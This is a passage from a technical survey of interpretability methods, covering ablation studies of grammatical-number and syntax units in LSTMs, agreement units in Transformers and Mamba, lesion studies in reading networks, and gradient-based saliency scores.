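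The short-range units may also explain some of the full network's mistakes. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the plural and singular units almost always held the right number, even when the network chose the wrong verb. They suspect that the short-range units, which follow the latest noun, outweighed the plural and singular units in such cases, but did not test this.

### The syntax unit

The network must detect where the subject's phrase ends to use the stored number at the right time. To find units that track sentence structure, Lakretz and colleagues used the activity of all units to predict how many grammatical phrases were still open at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", for example, the count is 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". The count tends to rise along a sentence, so they sampled words in a way that made count and position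 uncorrelated. A linear regression explained 85% of the variation in the count in new sentences, and a small group of units had unusually large weights.

Large regression weights can be misleading when units are correlated, so they also ablated this group and compared the result with those from ablating 1,000 random groups of the same size.

| Sentences | p-value against random ablations |
|---|---|
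| the boy near the cars | below 0.001 |
| the boy near the cars kindly | 0.011 |
| Natural text | 0.024 |
| the boys near the car kindly | 0.034 |
| the boys near the car | 0.052 |

The evidence is weaker than for the number units. A p-value of 0.052 means that about 52 of the 1,000 random groups did at least as much damage. A strict correction for five tests would require a p-value below 0.01, which only the top row meets.

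The activity of unit 1150, one of the syntax units, rose from the subject to the verb and dropped sharply afterwards. This pattern held across several sentence structures, including some with two other nouns and two other verbs in between. The other syntax units had no easily interpretable pattern.

Lakretz and colleagues then examined the recurrent weights, through which each unit's output affects the gates at the next word. They scaled each weight by the sending unit's maximum activity and measured how many standard deviations the scaled weight lay from the average.

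| Weight from unit 1150 to | Plural unit (776) | Singular unit (988) |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | +8.1 | +11.2 |
| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

Unit 1150 is positive between subject and verb, so these weights push the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, which protects the stored number. When unit 1150 turns negative after the verb, the same weights push the gates the other way, allowing the number units to store something new. The plural and singular units also inhibit each other, which should help the network settle on one number.

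### Which conclusions rest on ablation

Ablation alone supports the claim that this network needs units 776 and 988 for agreement across a noun of the opposite number, but needs neither when the subject and verb are close together. It also shows that the two units handle subjects of different number, and that the ten short-range units matter as a group for easy sentences.

The ablation results alone do not show that the number units store any information. If unit 776 raised the scores of plural verbs by the same small amount in every sentence, whatever the subject, ablating it would make the network produce too many singular verbs. Accuracy would fall for plural subjects, mostly in hard sentences, where the evidence is evenly balanced. The ablation results show much the same pattern. The recordings rule out this explanation, because the unit's activity depends on the subject and lasts until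 the verb. The output weights then show how that activity can favour the right verb form.

Almost all the evidence for unit 1150's role comes from sources other than ablation. The one-at-a-time ablations included the unit but did not single it out, and the later test removed it together with the other syntax units. Its activity and large weights make it very plausible that it controls the number units' gates. A direct test would hold unit 1150 at a low value between subject and verb and check whether the number units then overwrite the subject's number with that of the next noun.

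Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the network has learned to use sentence structure to some extent, and doesn't rely only on shortcuts such as copying the first noun's number. This conclusion depends on the syntax unit as well as the number units, because a unit that held the first noun's number until the next verb would give similar ablation results on these sentences.

### Italian and twenty trained networks

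*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, by most of the same researchers, repeats the work with the Italian LSTM from Gulordava and colleagues, which has the same design as the English one. The researchers also trained 19 more networks on the same text, changing only the random starting weights.

Grammatical number was less concentrated in the Italian network. In sentences like "the boys next to the woman", ablating unit 815, the network's most important, lowered accuracy from 94% to 75%. When the subject was singular and the noun in between was plural, accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%. No single ablation reduced any of the 20 networks to chance accuracy.

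The smaller of these drops was the more extreme, at 30.1 standard deviations from the average ablation, compared with 27.1 for the larger one. Removing most units has almost no effect, so the standard deviation is very small and even a loss of three points amounts to many standard deviations. This shows that unit 815 is exceptional among the network's units, but we need the accuracy to see how much the network depends on it.

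To measure how many units contribute to agreement, the researchers ranked the units by how much accuracy fell when each was removed alone, then removed the top one, the top two, and so on up to ten. When a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb, average accuracy fell to chance after two removals, and every network reached chance after fewer than four. Removing more units lowered average accuracy to about 10%, so the networks chose the singular verb in most cases. If the removals had only made the choice random, accuracy would have stayed near 50%. The result is consistent with a network that defaults to the singular and stores the evidence for a plural in a few units.

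In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit stored and held grammatical number much as in English. In seven of these, including the network with unit 815, that unit represented both singular and plural, using values of opposite sign. In the other 12, it responded to only one of the two, like the two English units.

Italian also allowed a test of gender. In "il bambino accanto alla madre è bello" ("the boy next to the mother is handsome"), the adjective has to match the masculine "bambino", not the feminine "madre". Ablating the top unit sharply reduced performance. With three units removed, performance averaged 0.56 across the 20 networks for masculine subjects followed by a feminine noun and 0.52 for the reverse, where chance is 0.5. Neither score fell below chance as more units were removed, so these ablations revealed no default gender. In the original Italian network, the most important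 gender unit held its value from the subject to the adjective, as the number units do.

### A prediction about nested sentences

If so few units carry number over a distance, the network should have trouble when it has to carry two numbers at once. For example, in "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids…", "loves" agrees with "girl" and "avoids" agrees with "son". When the network reaches "girl", its long-range units already hold the number of "son". The short-range units can't keep the number of "girl" because "fathers" will overwrite it before "loves".

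The researchers compared such sentences with two kinds of control. In one, the inner subject and verb were adjacent, as in "The son that the boy observes avoids". In the other, the first subject-verb pair ended before the second began, as in "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows". The network made almost no errors when one pair followed the other. When one pair was nested inside the other, it did better than chance on the outer verb, and also on the inner verb if that verb was next to its subject. If another noun came between the inner subject and verb, and the two subjects differed in number, the network did worse than chance on the inner verb, mostly giving it the number of the outer subject.

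This is stronger evidence for the mechanism than another ablation would have been, because the researchers predicted the failure from the small number of long-range units and then found it in new sentences. Long nested sentences are rare in the training text, so too little training on them could also explain poor performance. But that alone would not explain why the errors followed the outer subject's grammatical number. A useful further test would be to ablate unit 815 on these sentences, which should reduce errors on the inner verb if the mechanism is correct.

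The researchers also asked 61 Italian speakers to detect agreement errors in the same kinds of sentences. Like the network, they made more errors on inner verbs than on outer ones in nested sentences. But they remained slightly above chance on the hardest inner verbs (p = 0.028), and a mismatch between the two subjects was not significantly more harmful when a noun came before the inner verb. The similarity is poor evidence that people use the same mechanism.

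### Agreement units in large Transformers

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for grammar units in seven Transformers with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. A unit here is one coordinate of a layer's output. They used 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, each set contrasting grammatical sentences with versions that break a particular rule. For each rule, they used half of the pairs to select the units whose activity at the end of the sentence differed most between the two versions. They then set these units to zero and tested on the other half whether the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

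The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points. The random figures for zeroing are averages over four random draws.

| Share of units ablated | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1%, set to an average value | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

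Ablating 5% of the units did the most damage, but ablating random units did almost as much. Without this random control, the 5% ablation would have looked like the strongest evidence. At 0.5%, ablating the selected units did more than five times as much damage as ablating random ones, although the total effect was small. Setting ablated units to average values instead of zero also narrowed the gap between selected and random units, mainly because it made the random ablations more harmful.

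These averages cover all 67 rules, many of which have nothing to do with agreement, and the results vary widely between models. Zeroing 1% of units lowered accuracy by 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, but 0.76 in DeepSeek. The five models other than Gemma and Mistral lost about 3.9 points on average. These figures are therefore not directly comparable with the result for the English LSTM, where removing one of 1,300 units lowered accuracy by 44 points on one kind of sentence.

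A Transformer is less likely to keep number in single coordinates of this kind, because no gate acts on each one separately. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of dividing up the activity might reveal structure they missed. They chose units by how their activity differed between correct and incorrect sentences, which can pick out units that respond to an error without helping the model avoid it. Lakretz and colleagues instead ranked units by the damage that ablation caused.

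The paper's main finding is that the units selected for different kinds of agreement overlap. The rules included three kinds: between subject and verb, between determiner and noun ("these books"), and between a word like "herself" and the noun it refers to. On average, the units selected for each kind had between 15% and 23% in common with those for the other two kinds, and only 6–8% in common with those for rules unrelated to agreement. But when the researchers selected units using sentences with an odd noun or verb and no grammatical error, these had 13.33% in common with the agreement units, so some of the shared units may respond to anything unexpected. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also point out that the evidence for shared units is mostly correlational, because they did not ablate the shared units to see whether performance on several kinds of agreement fell.

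A Transformer can still contain a smaller and more specific mechanism. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced agreement in Pythia-1b to 18 neurons in its feed-forward layers and one attention head, which copies information from the subject to the position before the verb. After phrases like "The key to the cabinet", the model gave the correct verb a geometric average of about 32 times the probability of the wrong one. Holding the neurons and the head at their average values reduced this ratio to about two.

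Yao and colleagues also swapped activations between matching singular and plural sentences. When the 18 neurons and the head took their values from the other sentence, the model preferred the other verb form by a factor of about ten. A swap tests more than an ablation because it shows that these parts can determine which form the model chooses, not only that the model needs them. Such swaps would be a natural addition to the LSTM experiments.

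The ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns, but respond to singular nouns much as they do to words that aren't nouns. This resembles the singular default in the LSTMs. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, report a similar imbalance in another Transformer, Pythia-70M. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a large set. Removing plural features from a plural subject made the model choose singular verbs, while changing singular features had less effect. One plural feature mattered only when other words stood between the subject and verb, which resembles the LSTM's division between short and long distances.

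Solinsky and Pakhomov also found a feature that strongly and consistently favoured plural verbs when they switched it on at the end of phrases such as "The dog that the woman sees". When they recorded the feature in unaltered sentences, it followed the number of "woman", not of "dog" as they had expected, so the model was not using it to make the main verb agree with its subject.

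## When different sets of units cause the same damage

In the English LSTM, ablating one unit harmed agreement with plural subjects, and ablating another harmed agreement with singular ones. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and use it to infer how the brain is organized. If one patient can do task A but not task B, and another can do the reverse, the natural explanation is that each task depends on its own part of the brain and each patient has lost a different part.

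*Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes two patients with different reading problems. One read every regular word and every invented word correctly, but only 47% of irregular words. The other read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. Some researchers concluded that people read by two routes, one for looking up known words and one for applying spelling rules.

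If ablating part of a neural network impairs its performance, the network depends on that part, but it takes more evidence to show that the part performs the computation being studied.

### Lesions in reading networks

Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, trained a recurrent network to turn the letters of a word into semantic features. Its units feed back to one another until their values settle, so the network uses recurrence to identify single words rather than to read sentences. Hinton and Shallice damaged the network and compared its errors with those of people with deep dyslexia, who may read "forest" as "tree". Damage to virtually any part of the network produced the mix of errors characteristic of deep dyslexia, so the errors gave little indication of where the damage was.

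In 1995, Plaut reported a double dissociation in a similar network that had no separate modules. As Bullinaria describes it, the network learned 40 concrete and abstract words. Letters activated semantic features through a small hidden layer, and a group of "clean-up" units then helped the features settle on the right meaning. Removing connections from the letters to the hidden layer mainly impaired abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete ones. Two patients had shown the same contrast. One read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while the other read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

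The network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word, but a difference in how much each kind depended on each set was enough to produce a double dissociation. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the concrete words had more semantic features, so they benefited more from the recurrent connections and depended less on the direct ones.

Plaut also found that random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, and attributes them to the tails of the bell curve of the network's performance. If a researcher makes many random lesions and reports only the two most extreme, those two may look like a double dissociation by chance. This is one more reason to compare an ablation with many random ones.

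Bullinaria thinks the disagreement with Plaut is mostly about the word "module", since the two lesion sites did contribute differently to the two kinds of word. Bullinaria's own simulations, some of them with Chater, used networks with many spare units. These networks lost irregular items before regular ones and rare items before common ones, whether the damage consisted of removing units, removing connections or shrinking all the weights. They lost the items they had learned last first. An ablation may therefore most affect the cases that the network only just got right, wherever it processes them.

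In small networks, one unit's contribution to an output can be larger than the total of all contributions, because the others partly cancel it. Removing that unit then has a large and fairly arbitrary effect. This was common in a network with 30 hidden units but rare in one with 100. The LSTM's two number units also have unusually large effects, but recordings of their gates provide independent evidence of their role.

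### Selective units and important units

Researchers also look for important units by their activity, because a unit that responds strongly to one kind of input seems likely to matter for that input. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos et al., 2018) tested this idea on image classifiers by comparing each unit's class selectivity (how much more strongly it responds to one class of image than to others) with the damage from ablating it. Selective and unselective units were about equally important. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, more selective units tended to matter less (rank correlation −0.428). Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

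*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) objects that overall accuracy hides the effects of selective units. It found that ablating one unit could reduce accuracy on particular classes, and that single units were more specialised in this way than random directions, which mix many units. Single units had only a small advantage over random directions for overall accuracy.

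Redundancy is another problem. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites a study in which ablating units one at a time suggested that selectivity was unhelpful, while ablating many together suggested that it was beneficial. Ablation also cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units, so Leavitt and Morcos penalized selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that the networks did not need selective units and that learning them sometimes impaired performance. Similarly, in the GloVe experiments, new networks did well without the dimension the original ones relied on.

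### Finding the heads that respond to text boundaries

Jiang and Zhang tested whether the heads in Mamba that respond most clearly to text boundaries, such as newlines and the marker that opens a text, are the ones the model depends on there. A head's step size, which controls how strongly it overwrites its state, tends to be unusually large at these boundaries. Jiang and Zhang call this the state sink.

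They measured the number from which each head computes its step size, using 30 Wikipedia documents. They averaged each head's number for each class of token separately: opening markers, newlines, punctuation and words that follow a space. From each average, they subtracted the head's average on other tokens. A head counted as responding to a class if the difference exceeded 0.5, a threshold fixed in advance. Heads that responded only to the opening marker are called start specialists here, and those that responded to exactly two classes are called dual heads. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model, 5% of heads were start specialists and 35% were dual heads.

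The planned ablation grid had 12,096 combinations of model, intervention, set of units, range of layers, task and random seed. Jiang and Zhang ran half of them, leaving two of the four tasks for later. For the main Mamba-2 results, they compared the chosen heads with 30 random sets of other heads, each the same size as the chosen set.

They measured damage as the rise in loss in nats, the unit of loss under natural logarithms. Each additional nat divides the probability of the correct token by about 2.7. They scored the first eight tokens after the opening marker and, separately, the positions where the correct next token was a newline.

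Silencing the start specialists did more damage than silencing random heads in both Mamba-2 models and on two collections of text. This result, with 30 random controls, would usually be enough to call the specialists the circuit for text boundaries.

### Two sets with 13 heads in common

Jiang and Zhang then selected the heads with the highest activation instead. In the larger model, this set and the set of start specialists each contained 254 heads but shared only 13, about as many as would be expected if both sets were chosen at random from the model's 5,120 heads. In the model with 1.3 billion parameters, each set contained 251 heads and they shared 11.

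The table shows the rise in loss, in nats, beyond the average for random sets of the same size.

| Heads silenced | 1.3B, after opening marker | 1.3B, newlines | 2.7B, after opening marker | 2.7B, newlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start specialists | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Most active heads | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Shared heads only | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| Start specialists without shared heads | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
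| Most active heads without shared heads | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

Ablating the most active heads did more damage than ablating the start specialists in every column. The two sets shared 11 or 13 heads, which mattered on their own and might have explained why ablating either set did damage. After Jiang and Zhang excluded the shared heads, ablating at least one of the sets still did more damage than ablating random heads in every column.

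They conclude that the mechanism has no unique location. The evidence is strongest for newlines in the larger model, where ablating either set does damage even when the shared heads are excluded. In the other three columns, only one set does damage without the shared heads. For example, after the opening marker in the larger model, ablating the most active heads other than the shared 13 does no more damage than ablating random heads. One could still argue there that the start specialists are the right set and that the most active heads do damage only through the overlap. In the smaller model, the same argument favours the most active heads. Therefore, even if each column has a best set, neither selection method is reliable for both models.

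The size of the damage also depends on the text. On Wikipedia text, silencing the larger model's start specialists raised the loss on newlines by 7.32 nats in total, compared with 1.64 on a more varied collection that includes code and books. Jiang and Zhang suggest that the regular layout of Wikipedia articles ties a newline to the start of a text.

### Changing the step size or silencing the output

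Jiang and Zhang chose the start specialists by their step sizes, so they also tested whether changing the step sizes would do the same damage as silencing the heads. They either removed the part of the step size that depends on the input, leaving a learned constant, or set the step size to a median value. Neither change moved the loss by more than 0.16 nats in either Mamba-2 model, while silencing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats.

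Holding a head's step size constant does less damage than removing the head, as expected, because the head still reads and writes text. But the difference is very large, which shows that these heads are useful mainly for something other than the response Jiang and Zhang used to find them. The experiment doesn't identify this other function, because both ways of silencing the output had identical effects.

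In Mamba-1, changing the step size had a much larger effect. Setting it to zero for the start specialists raised the loss after the opening marker by 3.02 nats in a 130-million-parameter model and by 1.71 nats in a 2.8-billion-parameter one, almost as much as silencing the output. But this is a more drastic change than the one in Mamba-2, because it also removes the learned constant, so the channel writes nothing to its state.

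The Mamba-2 result seems to conflict with that of Yarden and colleagues, who changed the step sizes at the ten digits of a phone number. Retrieval accuracy was nearly perfect when they multiplied these step sizes by a large constant and very poor when they shrank them. Copying the step sizes from an unmarked phone book into a marked one removed the benefit of the mark.

The two experiments changed different things, however. Yarden and colleagues changed the step sizes across the network at exactly the words the model needed to remember. Jiang and Zhang changed them in only the 5–8% of heads chosen for their response to the opening marker, and measured general prediction near that marker. A model can depend heavily on its step sizes to store a phone number even if it hardly depends on whether particular heads respond to the beginning of a text.

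*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) is mainly about image classification, but Kousar and Zia also tested a small Mamba language model on copying. They gave it 256 random tokens followed by the same tokens again, so it could predict the second copy only from context. The intact model's loss was 5.81 nats lower on the second copy than on the first. When they fixed every layer's step sizes at the average for each position, this difference fell to 2.70 nats. It fell below 0.5 nats when they instead fixed either B, which controls writing to the model's state, or C, which controls reading from it. The step sizes therefore matter for copying, though B and C matter more.

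### A retrieval test with different controls

To test whether the damage extended beyond boundary predictions, Jiang and Zhang hid an item in a text of 1,024 tokens and checked whether the model could retrieve it, with ten trials at each of three depths. A trial counted as a success if the loss on the answer averaged less than 3 nats per token, which corresponds to a probability of about 5%. This threshold is lenient, but the average losses were far from it, at most 0.10 in the intact models and at least 8.67 without the start specialists.

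The table shows successes out of 30.

| Units silenced | Mamba-1, 2.8B | Mamba-2, 2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Start specialists | 0 | 0 |
| Random units, same number | 30 | 30 |
| Other units with the largest gate activations, same number | 0 | 30 |

The random control is a single draw, so it shows that not every ablation of this size destroys retrieval, but not how much random ablations vary. The stricter control in the last row ablates the units with the largest average gate activation, positive or negative, among those in each layer that are not start specialists.

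In Mamba-2, retrieval survives this control, so activation strength alone doesn't explain why the start specialists matter. In Mamba-1, the control destroys retrieval as completely as silencing the specialists does. Jiang and Zhang take this to mean that several different sets of channels are important in Mamba-1. This weakens their claim elsewhere that the specialists are a good guide to the mechanism in Mamba-1 but not in Mamba-2. Start specialists make up 29% of this Mamba-1 model's channels, so both ablations remove a large part of the network.

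Silencing Mamba-2's dual heads had an intermediate effect, reducing successes to 12 of 30. This is a much larger set, with 1,810 heads.

### Checking a set of units with a second probe

Jiang and Zhang recommend a check for anyone who locates a mechanism from one signal. The researcher selects units again using a different kind of signal, then separately ablates the units that appear only in the original set and those that appear only in the new one. If both ablations do more damage than random controls, neither set is the whole mechanism. The check takes two extra ablation runs.

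The result depends on which second signal is used to select units. Jiang and Zhang also compared the start specialists with the units that four other measures of the state sink selected. For each comparison, they divided the number of units in both sets by the number in either, so identical sets would score 1. The scores were between 0.07 and 0.15, against about 0.05 by chance, although they had predicted more than 0.4 for at least three of the measures. The methods had therefore selected mostly different units for the state sink before any ablation. A poor second signal could select units that have little to do with the mechanism, and a failure to find damage would then not show whether the original set is unique.

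They suspect that the problem arises in Mamba-2 because all the channels in a head share one step size, so no unit can respond to just one kind of boundary. To test whether larger units alone could explain it, they grouped Mamba-1 channels at random, with up to 64 in a group. The proportion of start specialists stayed at 29–30%, compared with 5% in Mamba-2. This counts against unit size as the explanation and is consistent with a role for the shared step size, but the two models also differ in state size and training data.

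Jiang and Zhang had not originally planned the step-size experiment or the comparison between the two sets of heads, and added both while revising the paper. They acknowledge that the uncertainty in their main comparisons with random controls reflects variation among the random sets, but not among documents or in how they selected the specialists. They did not test hybrid models.

### Matching the size of the change

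Silencing the same number of random heads controls for the number of units removed, but not for how much their removal changes the network's internal values. Kousar and Zia controlled for the size of this change in MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combine Mamba and attention blocks. Their method could carry over to language models, although their results may not.

They ablated a block by replacing its output with its average output, which changes the vector that passes through the network. As a control, they shuffled the numbers in this change before adding it to the vector. A change of (3, −1, 0), for example, might become (0, 3, −1), which has the same length but no longer corresponds to what the block computed. If the shuffled change does as much damage as the real one, the damage isn't evidence that the block's content matters.

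In the smallest MambaVision model, the most damaging ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points. Shuffled changes at the same place lowered it by an average of 1.29 points. That position seems to be sensitive to any change of that size, though someone using a standard analysis would have concluded that the block there was the model's most important. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the accuracy drops from real and shuffled changes differed by less than 0.02 points.

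The control can detect when content matters. In DeiT-Small, an image Transformer, real ablations of single layers lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones. Part of the contrast with MambaVision arises because single ablations do so little damage there that real and shuffled ones can't differ much. The share of total damage due to content in the smallest MambaVision model was similar to that in Swin-T, another image Transformer.

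Removing all six attention blocks of the smallest model together lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. When Kousar and Zia instead shuffled the blocks' changes in the same way within each stage of the network, so that the changes could still reinforce one another, accuracy fell by only 7.8 points. For the six Mamba blocks, removal lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and shuffling by 1.8. What the blocks compute clearly matters, but single ablations mostly fail to show this because the remaining blocks of the same type can compensate.

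Jiang and Zhang matched the number of heads in most of their controls and the strength of the gate activation in one, but not the size of the change in the heads' output. So some of the damage from their two sets could come from silencing heads with unusually large outputs. Shuffled changes would be a good test of this.

### Information that a model holds and information that it uses

The activity of dual heads can be a poor guide to their function. Their average responses to opening markers and newlines had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, compared with 0.53–0.54 for the start specialists. This is only weak evidence that dual heads process the two as the same kind of event, because random heads from the same layers reached 0.82–0.86 and a classifier could identify the type of boundary from either set with at least 99.6% accuracy.

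In the larger Mamba-2 model, silencing the start specialists raised the loss on newlines in Wikipedia text by 7.50 nats, while silencing the dual heads lowered it by 0.87. Silencing both raised it by 9.36, which is 1.86 more than silencing the specialists alone, so the dual heads were helpful once the specialists were gone. The measured importance of the dual heads therefore changes sign depending on which other heads are working.

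Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, found a similar gap between what one can read from a recurrent state and what one can change by editing it. They estimated how changes to the state affect later outputs, and used those estimates to translate the state into words the model is ready to produce. One prompt was about what lies north of the U.S. state that contains the Space Needle. At one layer of a Mamba-2 model, "Seattle" was the top word from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt, although the prompt doesn't mention the city.

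They then edited such concepts in both the recurrent state and the vector that passes between layers. If a model is working out the language of Brazil, for example, replacing Brazil with Mexico in these internal values should change the answer to Spanish. The edits produced the intended answer in 6 of 90 trials with Mamba-1, 7 with Mamba-2 and 6 with Mamba-3. A stronger edit placed the new concept among Mamba-2's five most likely next words in 333 of 335 trials. But on questions like the one about Brazil, the stronger edit often made the models output the concept itself instead of the answer.

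These models answer such questions poorly even without edits. Mamba-2 answered only 25 of the 90 original questions correctly, which limits how many edits could have succeeded. Wang and Reid also caution that a failed edit does not prove that the model does not use the information, since another kind of edit might work. In Mamba-3, editing the recurrent state alone with the stronger method succeeded in 16 trials, while editing both places at once succeeded in none.

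Some parts of a recurrent model have no substitute. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, trained simplified one-layer Mamba models to recall which value followed a given key, such as the 3 in "A 6 B 3". As with embeddings, one weight matrix can undo a rotation in another, so they examined matrix products that such rotations leave unchanged. These products had nearly the structure their theory predicted.

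In the theory of Koren and colleagues, the short convolution, which combines each token with the one before it, also places a key beside its value so that the state can store them as a pair. The simplified model's recall was nearly perfect with the convolution and failed completely without it. This ablation is more informative than most because they had worked out what the convolution should do before they removed it.

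## Gradient saliency and its bias towards recent words

Gradient saliency scores every word in a text with one forward and one backward pass, whereas erasing words or ablating units requires a new run of the network for each change. The backward pass, which is also used in training, calculates how fast the output changes with each number in the input. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to a word's embedding, not the effect of removing the word. In recurrent networks, gradients also tend to be larger for recent words, even when an earlier word determined the output.

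### Three sentences about a film

In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) adapted gradient saliency from image recognition, a year before two of them published the erasure experiments. They used the same film reviews and three kinds of network (plain recurrent, LSTM and bidirectional LSTM) as in those experiments. If S is the network's score for the correct label, the saliency of an embedding dimension e is the absolute value of the derivative, |∂S/∂e|. This approximates S as a straight line near the word's actual embedding and measures importance by the line's steepness.

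For "I hate the movie", all three networks had their largest gradients at "hate". The LSTM's gradients were more concentrated on that word than the plain network's, and the bidirectional LSTM's were almost zero everywhere else. In "I hate the movie that I saw last night", "hate" still stood out after seven or eight further steps, though the plain network also had large gradients at words unrelated to sentiment. Li and colleagues credited the LSTM gates with filtering out irrelevant words, and gave the same explanation after the erasure experiments.

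The third sentence was "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In the plain network, only the clause about the plot had sizeable gradients, as if "hate" no longer affected the output. Yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. When Li and colleagues gave it only "though the plot is interesting", it assigned a positive label with high confidence, so the opening clause must have determined the original label despite its small gradients. They conclude that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for highly nonlinear networks. One sentence cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a word with a small gradient can still be important.

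### Four scores based on gradients

Researchers later developed methods to correct this weakness. In the formulas below, x is the list of all the numbers in a text's embeddings and xᵢ is one of them. To score a whole word, they combine the scores of the numbers in its embedding, for example by adding them.

The plain gradient is

|∂S/∂xᵢ|

Gradient times input keeps the sign and multiplies by the input:

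xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference between the gradient and gradient times input with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra pound is worth more in the second investment. But for someone who put £1,000 into the first and £10 into the second, the products are £1,050 and £100, so most of the capital comes from the first. The gradient is a local score that measures the effect of small changes, while the product is meant to be a global score that measures how much each input contributed. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that researchers studying the inner workings of language models have since rediscovered gradient times input and call it attribution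 patching.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For text, they suggest an all-zero embedding as the baseline. The scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the actual input and the baseline, a property they call completeness. In practice, computing the average takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

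Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, average the gradient over n copies of the input with random noise added:

(1/n) · Σₖ ∂S(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

Each εₖ is a separate draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They found that the gradient for a pixel could change sharply between images that look identical to people, so a local average should be more meaningful than the value at one point. Noise of 10–20% of the input's range worked well, and using more than 50 copies brought little improvement. They tested the method only on images and judged it by how clear the maps looked, which is evidence of plausibility. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) points out that averaging leaves the underlying method unchanged, so its weaknesses remain.

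### When the scores match the effect of removal

The three-word recurrence used earlier to illustrate deletion halves the old state at each step and adds the next input, where the inputs are 1, 2 and 1. The gradients of the final state with respect to these inputs are therefore 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0.25, 1 and 1. Setting each input to zero in turn lowers the final state by exactly these amounts.

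This match depends on the network being linear. Ancona and colleagues show that the effect of zeroing an input equals that input times the average gradient between zero and its actual value. In a linear network the gradient is the same everywhere, so the average equals the gradient at the actual input. If the network passes its final state of 2.25 through tanh, the output is 0.978.

| Word | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Fall in output if zeroed |
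|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.109 | 0.014 |
| Second | 0.022 | 0.043 | 0.435 | 0.130 |
| Third | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.435 | 0.130 |

Gradient times input now scores the second word at only a third of the effect of zeroing it, because tanh is nearly flat at 2.25. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each input hardly helps, raising the third word's average gradient only from 0.0435 to about 0.0445. Integrated gradients add up to the full output, but they are far larger than the effects of removing single words, because the other two words keep tanh fairly close to 1.

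Integrated gradients can also give a score of zero to a word that the output depends on. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is zero. The first input is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline, so it gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0. But setting the second input to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. They consider it subjective whether these scores are better than giving each input half, as a method based on Shapley values does. The score of zero is misleading for a researcher who wants to know the effect of removing an input.

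### Why early gradients fade

A recurrent network has to pass information about an early word through every later state. By the chain rule, the gradient for the word at step t is therefore a product:

∂S/∂xₜ = ∂S/∂h_T · ∂h_T/∂h_T₋₁ · … · ∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ · ∂hₜ/∂xₜ

where T is the last step. There is one factor in the middle for every later word. If these factors are mostly below 1, the gradient shrinks with distance, and if they are mostly above 1, it grows.

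In an LSTM, the forget gate largely determines how much the gradient shrinks at each step back in time. If one ignores the influence of earlier outputs on the gates and the candidate, the derivative of the new cell state with respect to the old one is the forget gate. The gradient therefore fades at the same rate as the stored content, and a forget gate of 0.9 leaves about 4% of both after 30 steps.

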